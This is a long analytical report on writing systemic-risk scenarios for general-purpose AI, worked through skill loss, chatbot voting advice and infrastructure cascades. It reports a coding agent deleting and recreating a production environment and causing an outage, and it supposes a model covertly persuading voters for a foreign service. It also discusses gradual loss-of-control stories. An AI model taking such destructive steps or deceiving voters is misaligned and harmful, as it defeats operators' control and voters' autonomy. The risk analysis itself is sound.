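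The share of work delegated never changes here, so this is not yet a loop. To make it one, suppose the office starts by delegating half its work and delegates another 0.5 percentage points for every percentage point of skill that officials have lost. Skill then falls to 38% after seven years, when the office is delegating 81% of its work. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

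| Assumption | Skill after seven years | Year in which skill falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| Half the work delegated throughout | 48% | 7 |
| A quarter delegated | 70% | 14 |
| Four fifths delegated | 30% | 4 |
| Half delegated, but skill falls by a tenth of that share, not a fifth | 70% | 14 |
| Closed loop: delegation rises as skill falls | 38% | 6 |
| Closed loop, but the office cuts delegation to a fifth after three years | 60% | 12 |
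| Half delegated, with yearly training that restores a tenth of the lost skill | 63% | Never |

The second and fourth rows give the same result because the formula multiplies the share delegated by the harm delegation does. An office that cannot delegate less could get the same benefit by making delegation less harmful, for example by having officials form their own view before they see the draft.

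The feedback loop makes little difference to skill at first. After two years, officials retain 81% of their skill if delegation stays at half and 80% if it rises, a gap too small for any realistic test to detect. The share delegated would distinguish the two cases easily, since it would be 50% in one and 60% in the other. An office that tests only its staff could therefore confirm that skill is falling without discovering that the loss leads to more delegation, which reduces skill further.

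Without training, skill keeps falling towards zero, whereas training makes it level off at about 53%, just above the level at which the loss is assumed to become hard to reverse. Whether anything counteracts the decline may therefore matter more than the exact rate of loss.

Declining skill is not itself the harm, however. Suppose that the model makes a mistake in 2% of its drafts, that officials at full skill catch 80% of these mistakes, and that this rate falls in proportion to their skill. At first the office delegates 50,000 assessments a year, and officials miss 200 of the 1,000 mistakes in them. After seven years of the closed loop they miss about 1,100 a year, because there are more drafts and the officials are worse at checking them. But if the model's error rate has fallen to 0.3% in the meantime, they miss only about 170. A rapidly improving model can therefore more than make up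 for the loss of skill, at least until it is unavailable or fails in some new way. Bales deliberately sets such benefits aside to study how things might go badly wrong, but someone estimating a risk for the Code has to include them.

### Whether anything could count against the story

Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which people lose influence while the economy grows, so conventional statistics look excellent. A critic may fairly ask what evidence would count against this account, if prosperity is compatible with it and hardship would seem to confirm it. Kasirzadeh's timeline has no units, and Bales claims only that the path to catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth exploring.

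Bales defends this modest aim by comparing it with NASA's practice of modelling how a mission might fail without proving that it will. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but a signatory still has to estimate its probability afterwards. The metrics Kulveit and colleagues propose are a better reply, because collecting the figures could reveal that human influence is not declining. But they admit that many of the systems they would like to measure lack an external reference point, and without expected values, almost any figure could fit the scenario.

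The objection therefore holds against the large stories as published, but not against a single loop with dated predictions. If the tax officials still score 95% after two years, the assumed loss of 10% a year is wrong, since it would have left them at 81%. Someone attached to the scenario could always say the decline will come later, so the writer should fix the dates before the results arrive.

There are also reasons not to wait for good evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. This advice supports keeping a record of the loop, but it isn't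 evidence that the loop is real.

### What happens when people push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that reinforces the risk. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, which has a stronger tradition of job protection and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States. Jedlička would replace the single downward path with a set of branches, some of which lead to open conflict.

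The criticism is slightly overstated but right in substance. Opposition appears in both works but never slows the loop for long. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens whose resistance to surveillance provokes more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but say that a state equipped with AI may suppress unrest before it becomes effective.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the suggestion that the state, the economy and culture would keep one another in check. They reply that influence between these systems can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system may also weaken another. For example, state support for people who have lost their jobs to AI makes them more dependent on a state that relies less on their taxes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* raises a related doubt, since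 a company's safety processes cannot be relied on to correct a drift that works through those same processes. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but leaves such effects out.

These replies show that correction can fail, but not that it will. The tobacco example is also evidence that correction can work, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking. Jedlička's history is not decisive either, since Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Jedlička also does not offer a full procedure for building scenarios.

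Jedlička is right on the narrower question of how to write a scenario. For each loop that makes a harm worse, the writer should describe at least one that would reduce it, including who would start it, what they would need to notice and how long they would take. In the tax office, an auditor might start such a loop by comparing a sample of assessments with the original returns. If the auditor's findings lead the office to cut delegation to a fifth after three years, officials still have 60% of their skill after seven years, compared with 49% if the cut comes after five years. An auditor who used the same model to check the files might not find any errors.

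Correction also makes it harder to judge a scenario afterwards. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. Expectations can also change what people do on a smaller scale. If the tax office reads the scenario and starts training its staff, the predicted decline will not occur, and the scenario will look mistaken even though it was useful. The writer should therefore predict only what will happen if the office neither trains its staff nor delegates less.

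### One model among many

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, changing one participant leaves a structural risk much the same, so a provider can say that withdrawing its model would only send the tax office to a competitor. This creates a difficulty for providers because the Code requires scenarios for risks that stem from a particular model.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions for risks that nobody can deal with alone. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and call for international coordination. Chin, whose six catastrophes include a gradual loss of control, expects much of the risk management to happen downstream of the model. These recommendations are sensible for governments and society, but they don't specify what a provider should examine before its next release.

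The objection therefore holds for the production web. Two competing models could play the same part in that story, and nothing in it would help a provider choose between two versions of its own model. The tax office is different, even before anyone has worked out one provider's share of the harm. The provider controls neither the workload nor the training budget, but it does influence how much practice officials lose with each task they delegate. One version of the model might present a finished assessment, while another might ask for the official's judgement first and then point out where it disagrees.

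If the second version halved the yearly loss of skill, officials would retain 70% of their skill after seven years instead of 48%. The provider could check this in one year by giving each version to a separate group of officials and then testing both groups without the model. The predicted scores are 90% and 95%, so the groups would have to be large enough to reveal a difference of five points.

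## Worked scenario: chatbots and an election

Nobody can rerun an election without chatbots to see what difference they made. A scenario about slanted voting advice therefore has to combine separate measurements of how slanted the answers are, how many voters ask for advice, and how many change their vote as a result. Regulators and researchers have measured the slant fairly well. They know less about how many voters ask, and the large experiments on AI persuasion mostly measured outcomes other than changed votes.

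### Testing the advice

In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a comparison of four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online questionnaires that match voters to parties. The authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat for voting advice, using 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). According to the authority's press release, one of two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) puts the shares at 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Four other parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

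Fifteen parties sat in parliament and the authority used the same number of profiles for each, so a tool that matched every profile to its own party would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first about 13% of the time. Comparing the chatbots' results with that figure exaggerates how much they would favor these parties among real voters. Forecasters expected the two parties to win the most seats, so many real users would have agreed with one of them. A provider that repeats the test should weight each profile by the number of voters it represents.

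In the Dutch case, the chatbots recommended one party to right-wing profiles and the other to left-wing profiles, at the expense of the parties in between, so the lean was also not a simple tilt to the left or right. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a language model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for that side of the spectrum. If so, the cause may be how much text exists about each party, which would affect every chatbot trained on the web. But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a young right-wing party with relatively little press coverage. A provider therefore has to measure the lean, because it can't work it out from newspaper archives.

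Researchers in Denmark ran a similar test in February and March 2026 (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). When the models filled in a political questionnaire themselves, all of them came out at or left of the centre. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) likewise reports a slight left lean in most larger models. The researchers in Denmark then asked the models to advise fictitious voters, and the parties that gained were the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives first. A model's own questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to which party benefits from its advice.

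Careful instructions do not seem to solve the problem. According to a paper published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, voting aids that developers had built on general-purpose models for municipal elections gave unreliable answers even under very strict instructions. The paper cites a regional broadcaster's report that one aid recommended parties that were not standing.

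### The scenario written out

Suppose that 10 million people vote in a country that fills 150 seats by proportional representation, in one national constituency. Two of its parties, Blue and Teal, have similar programmes, but Blue is much larger. (The country and its figures are invented.)

In the weeks before the election, 30% of voters use a chatbot, and 10% of those, or 300,000 people, ask it which party suits them. One of them types in her views on rents, railways and taxes. Teal fits them better, but the chatbot recommends Blue and gives accurate reasons. The same thing happens to one in five of those who ask, or 60,000 people. Most of them ignore the advice or had already decided, but one in ten votes for Blue instead of Teal. This moves 6,000 votes from Teal to Blue, equal to 2% of the 300,000 people who asked.

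The provider has no incident to investigate. Nobody complains, because the answers are polite and contain no false statements. Teal does slightly worse than the polls predicted, but the shortfall is much smaller than the usual polling error.

A regulator might publish a test eight days before the vote, as the Dutch authority did. Even that late, a provider could still send users to an independent questionnaire, and de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that many people turn to voting aids only in the last few days. In the scenario, however, no regulator runs a test, and the providers have checked their chatbots only for hate speech and for false information about polling stations.

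The provider can check the one-in-five figure itself. If the figure came from 3,000 weighted profiles, its margin of error would be only about one and a half percentage points. Exposure is harder to establish. de León and colleagues surveyed 1,220 Dutch citizens and found that 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on parties, candidates or election issues, including 17% of people under 35 and 6% of those aged 55 and over. In the invented country, 10% of voters would be a million people, more than three times the number assumed. But some people who say they are likely to ask never will, and others may be embarrassed to admit that they do.

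### Why 6,000 errors can shift 6,000 votes or 77

Suppose the chatbots make just as many mistakes but in no particular direction, so that each of the 6,000 voters is as likely to move from Blue to Teal as from Teal to Blue. The gains and losses then nearly cancel, because the typical imbalance after many random moves is the square root of their number, here about 77 votes. The same number of people vote differently because of bad advice, but the parties' totals barely change.

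Competition between chatbots gives an election only limited protection. Suppose four chatbots each advise a quarter of the 300,000 people, with each chatbot leaning at random towards Blue or Teal. If each moves 1,500 votes, the combined shift is typically about 3,000 votes (1,500 × √4). In one case out of eight, all four lean the same way and the full 6,000 votes move. The errors don't cancel well because there are only four chatbots, and each repeats its own lean to 75,000 people.

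The chatbots' political leans may not be independent either. The Dutch authority found the same two parties at the top across the four chatbots it tested, and the Danish models all placed themselves on the same side of the spectrum or at its centre. Two chatbots with different names may also run on the same model. A provider should therefore find out how many separate models the country's voters consult, just as someone assessing discrimination would ask how many employers rely on the same model.

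### What the persuasion experiments measured

The figure of one in ten who follow the advice is the weakest input. Several large experiments seem to offer a replacement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) reports on conversations in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, Nature) reports four experiments, on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises the US election experiment, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

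Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters who could choose the issues and prepare. The models won by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the model could supply. The team questioned participants again in September 2026, in the longest follow-up so far.

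| Experiment | Shift just after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 11.8 points for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o | 36–42% after a month, for an earlier version |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters | About a third after a month, across the four experiments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

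None of these numbers can replace the 2% in the scenario, because the researchers measured attitudes on a scale, and a shift of ten points does not mean that ten people in a hundred change their vote. Someone whose support for a party falls from 80 to 70 will still vote for it, while someone wavering at 51 may switch after a shift of two. Conversations can also affect actions differently from attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, conversations with a model made people noticeably more willing to sign real petitions. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, conversations packed with information, which change opinions most, do less to produce political action.

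The experimental conditions were also unusual. In the experiments in the table, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas a chatbot with an unintended lean is answering a question. Participants in the 2026 study were paid, and half of their conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics.

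Not all of these differences make ordinary advice weaker. People who ask which party suits them want an answer they can use, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites evidence that users consider chatbots unbiased and so resist them less. The effect also doesn't depend on a long exchange. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, but the figures imply that the message alone moved people by about seven points.

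A provider could get a better estimate by adapting the design of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). That study randomly assigned people either to talk to a model from one of four companies or to receive a placebo, such as a video unrelated to politics. For the scenario, one group would get advice from the ordinary chatbot and another from a version with the lean corrected. Neither version would be instructed to persuade. Each group would need roughly 6,000 to 10,000 people, depending on how popular Blue is, to detect a difference of two percentage points in the vote for Blue. The largest experiments have been several times that size.

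The estimate also depends on when voters get the advice. If the effect on votes faded as fast as the effect on attitudes did in the experiments, advice given a month before the election would move about 2,300 votes instead of 6,000, and advice given ten months before would move about 840. Repeated conversations might keep the effect alive, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still have to test.

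### From votes to seats

With 10 million votes and 150 seats, one seat corresponds to about 66,700 votes. A seat would be fairly certain to move from Teal to Blue only if the lean changed the votes of about 22% of the 300,000 people exposed, which is eleven times the assumed rate. A provider might conclude from these figures that the risk is negligible.

But a party can be only a few hundred votes short of its next seat. If Blue is equally likely to be anywhere between two seats, an extra 6,000 votes give it about a 9% chance of gaining one. The 77 votes from random errors give it about a 0.1% chance. The table shows the average effect under different assumptions. Its 10% rows use a deliberately high rate. That rate is loosely based on Particle News's report that attitudes and voting intentions shifted by around ten percentage points in Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland.

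| People exposed | Share who change their vote | Votes moved | Average gain in seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 0.09 |
| 300,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 0.45 |
| 300,000 | 22% | 66,700 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 1.5 |

Raising either input alone moves less than one seat on average, but raising both moves one and a half. A provider that knows only that its chatbot leans politically cannot tell which row of the table applies. Exposure may be three times higher than assumed and the share of people who change their vote five times higher, but either could also be lower. The estimate is therefore a range, from almost no seats to one or two.

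The order in which parties finish can also matter, apart from the number of seats they win. International IDEA's *Netherlands Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* gives the liberal party D66 16.9% of the vote and the PVV 16.8%, on a turnout of 78.3% among 13.6 million registered voters, so the gap was at most a few tens of thousands of votes. The order mattered there because all the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported beforehand that the party in second place would therefore probably supply the prime minister. In the invented country, 6,000 votes moved from Teal to Blue would put Blue ahead of any third party that led it by less than that. If the votes came instead from the party ahead of Blue, they would overturn a lead of almost 12,000, since each vote would be added to Blue's total and subtracted from that party's.

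D66 came first in the Dutch election although the chatbots seldom recommended it, so the chatbots are unlikely to have had a large effect on the result. Without them, D66 might have won by a little more, or by a little less if the authority's warning made voters suspicious of the chatbots' advice. The published vote totals cannot show which.

### The same election with an attacker

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants Blue in government because Blue opposes sanctions. It sets up 500 accounts on messaging apps and local forums and has a model hold conversations through them, posing as worried residents. The accounts reach 60,000 people, and one in ten switches from Teal to Blue, which again shifts 6,000 votes.

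All six parts of the actor-and-pathway format are now easy to fill in. The persuasion experiments also become much more relevant, because in this version the service instructs the model to persuade. Bengio and colleagues classify influence and manipulation as malicious use. That classification and the Code's category of harmful manipulation both fit this version better than the one with the unintended lean.

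| | Unintended lean | Foreign campaign |
|---|---|---|
| How it reaches voters | They come to the chatbot | The accounts have to find them |
| What to measure | The average answer to an ordinary question | How well the model persuades when told to |
| What might give it away | Differences between parties across thousands of answers | Similar accounts that all start at the same time |
| What the provider can do | Correct the model or refer voters elsewhere | Close accounts, refuse to write the messages |
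| What happens afterwards | The lean may return with the next version | The service may switch to another company's model |

The campaign is probably limited more by how many people it can reach than by how persuasive the model is. Hackenburg and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that identity checks on platforms can keep an AI system from reaching the people it is supposed to persuade. A popular chatbot doesn't face that obstacle. A provider that wrote only the attacker version of the scenario could therefore find that its model is hard to misuse on a large scale and miss the 300,000 people who had asked for advice on their own initiative.

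Safeguards against one version of the scenario may do little against the other. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade people and may present information selectively. Such a warning makes sense against a campaign, but a voter who remembers it might still trust an ordinary chatbot, correctly believing that nobody has told it to favour Blue.

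The two versions can also interact. If the intelligence service learned that popular chatbots already favoured Blue, it could encourage people to ask them, without writing any political messages.

### Describing harm to civic discourse

Large online platforms had to describe harm to elections before AI providers did, because Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA cover negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes. EU law defines neither term. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* traces how officials, researchers and campaigners came to treat disinformation as one of the main risks, although the two articles never mention it. The European Commission's first guidelines on reducing risks under the DSA concerned Russian disinformation operations and interference in elections more generally. Yet researchers still disagree about how common online disinformation is and whether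 it changes how people vote. People tend to interpret a category this vague in terms of harms they already know how to describe, and here they interpreted it as an attack on elections.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy proposed a more systematic method before the Commission issued its election guidelines. Calabrese and Reich (2024), in *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, first define a healthy public debate as one that is open to a wide range of voices, respects differences, keeps to the facts, and lets citizens engage with their representatives. They then look for ways a platform could damage each of these qualities. For elections, they mark whether each risk matters most before, during or after the vote.

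The resulting list includes third-party interference and, separately, "asymmetric amplification" of content from different contenders, which is most relevant before election day. This second risk can arise without an attacker and resembles the lean in voting advice. The method has limits for an AI provider because it concerns platforms that distribute other people's posts, and it uses plus signs to show when a risk is relevant without estimating its size.

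Still, starting from a healthy debate changes the assessment. 6,000 votes will usually be too few to change the result, but if the harm is that voters cannot learn about the full range of parties, it has already affected 60,000 people, whether or not they followed the advice. A provider could set a limit on this harm, for example that no more than 5% of those who ask should be recommended a large party when a smaller one fits better. The chatbots in this scenario exceed that limit fourfold, even if Blue wins the election easily.

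The limit depends on what counts as balanced advice, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that such questions cannot be settled without value judgements. A chatbot could recommend each party equally often, in proportion to its support, or according to how well it matches the user's views. If a user asks which party suits them, matching their views is the easiest standard to defend because it is what they asked for. But that standard does not settle how a chatbot should summarise an election campaign. Equal space would make tiny parties look more significant than they are, while space in proportion to support would favour parties that are already large.

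Critics have also found the Code vague. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls for "civic discourse and electoral processes" to be a separate category, as in the DSA. It overlooks the mention of democratic processes among the examples in Appendix 1.1, but is right that a provider learns very little from those two words. The organisation's own list of threats is more concrete and includes deepfakes that discourage people from voting, fake news about candidates and forged election records. Most of these require someone who intends to deceive. The listed threat closest to an unintended lean is a model that repeats society's biases and so marginalises certain voices. The organisation also objects that the AI Act treats election-related systems as high-risk only if their makers intend them to influence votes, which is hard to prove for a tool with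 many uses.

The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice at all, and van der Burgt compares this with how they refuse to help with improvised weapons. A refusal would prevent the most obvious form of the harm, but it would also take away something useful. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to feel better informed after a chatbot explained political terms to them.

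A refusal to name a party would not remove the lean from other answers either. Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish study, points out that political bias can also appear in the arguments a chatbot chooses to emphasise. If the invented chatbots refused to name a party, the voter who cares about rents and railways could still ask for a summary of the parties' housing policies and receive four sentences on Blue and one on Teal. A provider that tests only whether its model declines to recommend a party would count this as a success, so it should also compare how the model describes each party's policies when the user hasn't mentioned voting.

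## Worked scenario: failures that spread through critical infrastructure

In the election scenario, nobody had an incident to investigate. When infrastructure fails, everyone notices, and engineers can often establish the order of events to the second. The scenario writer has to explain how a fault that would be minor at one operator comes to affect many. The systemic risks listed in *Recital 110* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, include disruptions of critical sectors and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city".

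Failures spread in two main ways. In a common-cause failure, many operators fail together because they share a component, as when ten hospitals have bought the same faulty model of generator. In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. A power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks, for example, and a hospital then runs out of water. The remedies differ. Buying different generators protects the ten hospitals, but the hospital without water needs a tank.

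An attacker could start either kind of failure, but two of the best-documented recent cases began without an attack. AI caused neither, so they are evidence only of how such failures work.

### An update that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash of 19 July 2024 came from an error in a feature added that February to detect certain attacks. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of data to check, but the software supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months, because the tests and the first few updates allowed any value in the 21st place. On 19 July, an update required the software to check the 21st value, and the computers crashed when it tried to read data that wasn't there.

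CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in that field, and the program that checked new updates assumed that 21 values would arrive. The company's remedies included releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small test group, and letting customers choose when and where to install them. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again. Computers running Linux or macOS never used the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so organisations that ran those systems alongside Windows kept some computers working.

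The security product contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from them. The incident matters for a scenario because one supplier could change thousands of organisations' computers at the same moment, and because the fault had been there for five months before anything triggered it.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators. The slides for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describe the sequence of events.

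| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | A further 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The voltage was too high. Power plants can help to hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. When a plant disconnected to protect its equipment, it stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose further, and the next plant disconnected. Disconnecting is a sensible precaution for a plant's owner, but many plants had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.

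Several other conditions left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, against 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could get closer to the level at which plants disconnect. Many renewable plants could not respond to changes in voltage. Operators manually switched the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was connected. The automatic defences cut off customers as intended, but doing so addresses a shortage of power and could not bring the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page attributes the event to many interacting factors, none of them AI. The chair of ENTSO-E's board also saw no sign of a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia.

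Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. The three waves of disconnections in the table totaled only 2,010 MW.

The blackout was a cascade, but it also had something of a common cause. Plants with different owners disconnected within a second of each other because they had similar weaknesses and faced the same voltage. Real scenarios will often combine the two, and a writer who considers only one will miss how much each adds to the other.

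### How a general-purpose model could add to both

A model can become a shared component without anyone planning it. Electricity companies, waterworks and hospitals buy software for sorting alarms, scheduling repairs or detecting intruders, and several vendors may build on the same model. An operator that bought its main and backup systems from different vendors could then depend on one model provider for both. An outage at the provider would stop both systems, and after a faulty update both may make the same mistake. The faulty update is worse in one respect, because operators notice an outage sooner than they notice bad advice.

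AI may also make faulty updates to ordinary software more likely. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI is uncovering many software flaws that firms must patch quickly, before attackers exploit them. Breeden added that patching can also cause disruption, and gave CrowdStrike as the example. The CrowdStrike crash is a reason to release updates to a few customers at a time, but each day of delay leaves the other customers exposed to attack.

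Similar decisions can do damage even when no component is faulty. Suppose that AI agents manage the charging of 300,000 electric cars and all use the same price forecast. If each car draws 7 kilowatts and the agents all stop charging when the price jumps, each agent saves its owner money, but the grid loses 2,100 MW of demand at once, slightly more than the generation that disconnected in those three waves in Spain. This has a partial precedent, since the ENTSO-E panel found that some plants changed their output so abruptly that the effect on voltage resembled switching equipment on or off.

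AI could make cascading failures worse by removing the time people have to intervene. One company's AI agent might respond within seconds to another company's outage by cancelling orders or rerouting traffic, and a third company's agent might respond to those changes. Staff who are out of practice, like the officials in the invented tax office, will take longer to run things by hand.

Evidence that AI tools have already contributed to outages is thin and disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage of one system at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder, engineers had let the agent make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" for a service that lets customers track their costs. Amazon rejected this account and blamed "user error, specifically misconfigured access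 controls, not AI as the story claims", as quoted by the software company Docker. Docker reasonably replies that giving an autonomous agent such access was a structural decision. The two explanations can both be true, because an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon's correction next to the press reports.

On either account, the outage affected one service at one company and did not spread. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did not shut anything down. A provider therefore has good evidence that shared software can fail everywhere at once and some evidence that agents take destructive steps, but it has to infer that an agent could cause such a widespread failure.

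### A storm in January

Suppose that 300 operators run a country's power networks, waterworks, telephone systems and hospitals. Sixty of them use an assistant that sorts alarms and recommends which equipment to disconnect. They bought it from five different vendors, but all five build on the same model. (The country and its figures are invented.)

On a Tuesday in January, the provider releases a new version that is better at spotting intruders but mistakes the garbled readings of wet sensors for signs of an attack. Nobody could tell the two versions apart in dry weather. A storm arrives on Thursday evening, and within an hour all 60 assistants recommend disconnecting the equipment that controls pumps, switches or ventilation. At 48 of the operators, somebody remembers the weather and overrules the advice. At the other 12, tired staff agree or the software acts by itself, and the service stops.

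This is the common cause, and the cascade starts from those 12. A waterworks that has stopped its pumps can no longer supply a hospital, so the hospital sends its patients to a neighbouring hospital. The second hospital could normally cope, but its own ventilation is off. Operators often plan to rely on one another in an emergency, and a common cause removes that help when they need it.

Releasing the update in stages might not have prevented this. If the provider had started with 5% of customers, three operators would have received the new version on Tuesday, and two dry days would have passed without a complaint. CrowdStrike's fault, by contrast, would have crashed the first computers to receive the file. To catch a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, the provider needs to run records of past storms through both the old and new versions and compare their advice.

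### The simplest model of a cascade

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. One failure triggers R others on average, these trigger R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

expected total per initial failure = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10, so the 12 failures in the storm would become 24 or 120. The second figure is somewhat too high for a country with only 300 operators, because the formula allows the same operator to fail twice. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can continue until no operators are left to fail or somebody stops it.

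R is roughly the number of operators that depend on the failed one, multiplied by the chance that each of them fails as a result. Five dependents with a 10% chance each give an R of 0.5. If that chance rises to 18%, R is 0.9 and the expected total number of failures is five times as large. An increase of eight percentage points could easily go unnoticed. AI could cause it if operators stop training people to work by hand, keep smaller reserves because forecasts have become more accurate, or choose a backup that turns out to use the same model as the main system. AI might also reduce R by finding faults sooner or helping engineers restart equipment, and a scenario should mention both effects.

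An expected total of 10 is an average, so a typical cascade need not involve ten failures. The table is based on the assumptions that there are very many operators and that each failure triggers others independently and at random (a Poisson distribution).

| R | Expected total | Chance that the first failure triggers no others | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically zero |
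| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 4.1% |

At R = 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but the 1.7% that reach a hundred failures account for about a third of the total. A company that has recorded 20 incidents would have a 70% chance of never having seen one of these large cascades, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its incidents stay small. The third column is also a poor warning sign, because it barely changes between R = 0.8 and R = 0.95 while the expected total number of failures quadruples.

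Averaging R across days is also misleading. If R is 0.5 on half of all days and 0.9 on the other half, its average is 0.7, which gives an expected total of 3.3. But the expected total is 2 on the first group of days and 10 on the second, so the correct average is 6. The writer should therefore estimate R separately for bad days, such as the evening of a storm, especially if the fault is more likely to appear on those days.

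The model's weakest assumption is that R stays the same during a cascade. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, which made the next disconnection more likely. The second wave was about twice the size of the first, and the third was larger again, as one would expect with R above 1. The formula would have been of little use by then, but it is more helpful before a cascade, for comparing measures. With R at 0.9, either halving the number of initial failures or reducing R to 0.8 halves the expected total.

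### Borrowing the format of a financial stress test

No single operator can supply the value of R for the formula. Financial regulators face a similar problem, because each firm knows its own plans but not what everyone else will do. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in June 2023, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes and funds how they would respond to the same hypothetical crisis. This format starts with a shock to everyone and has the participants work out what happens next, whereas an actor-and-pathway scenario follows one path to one event.

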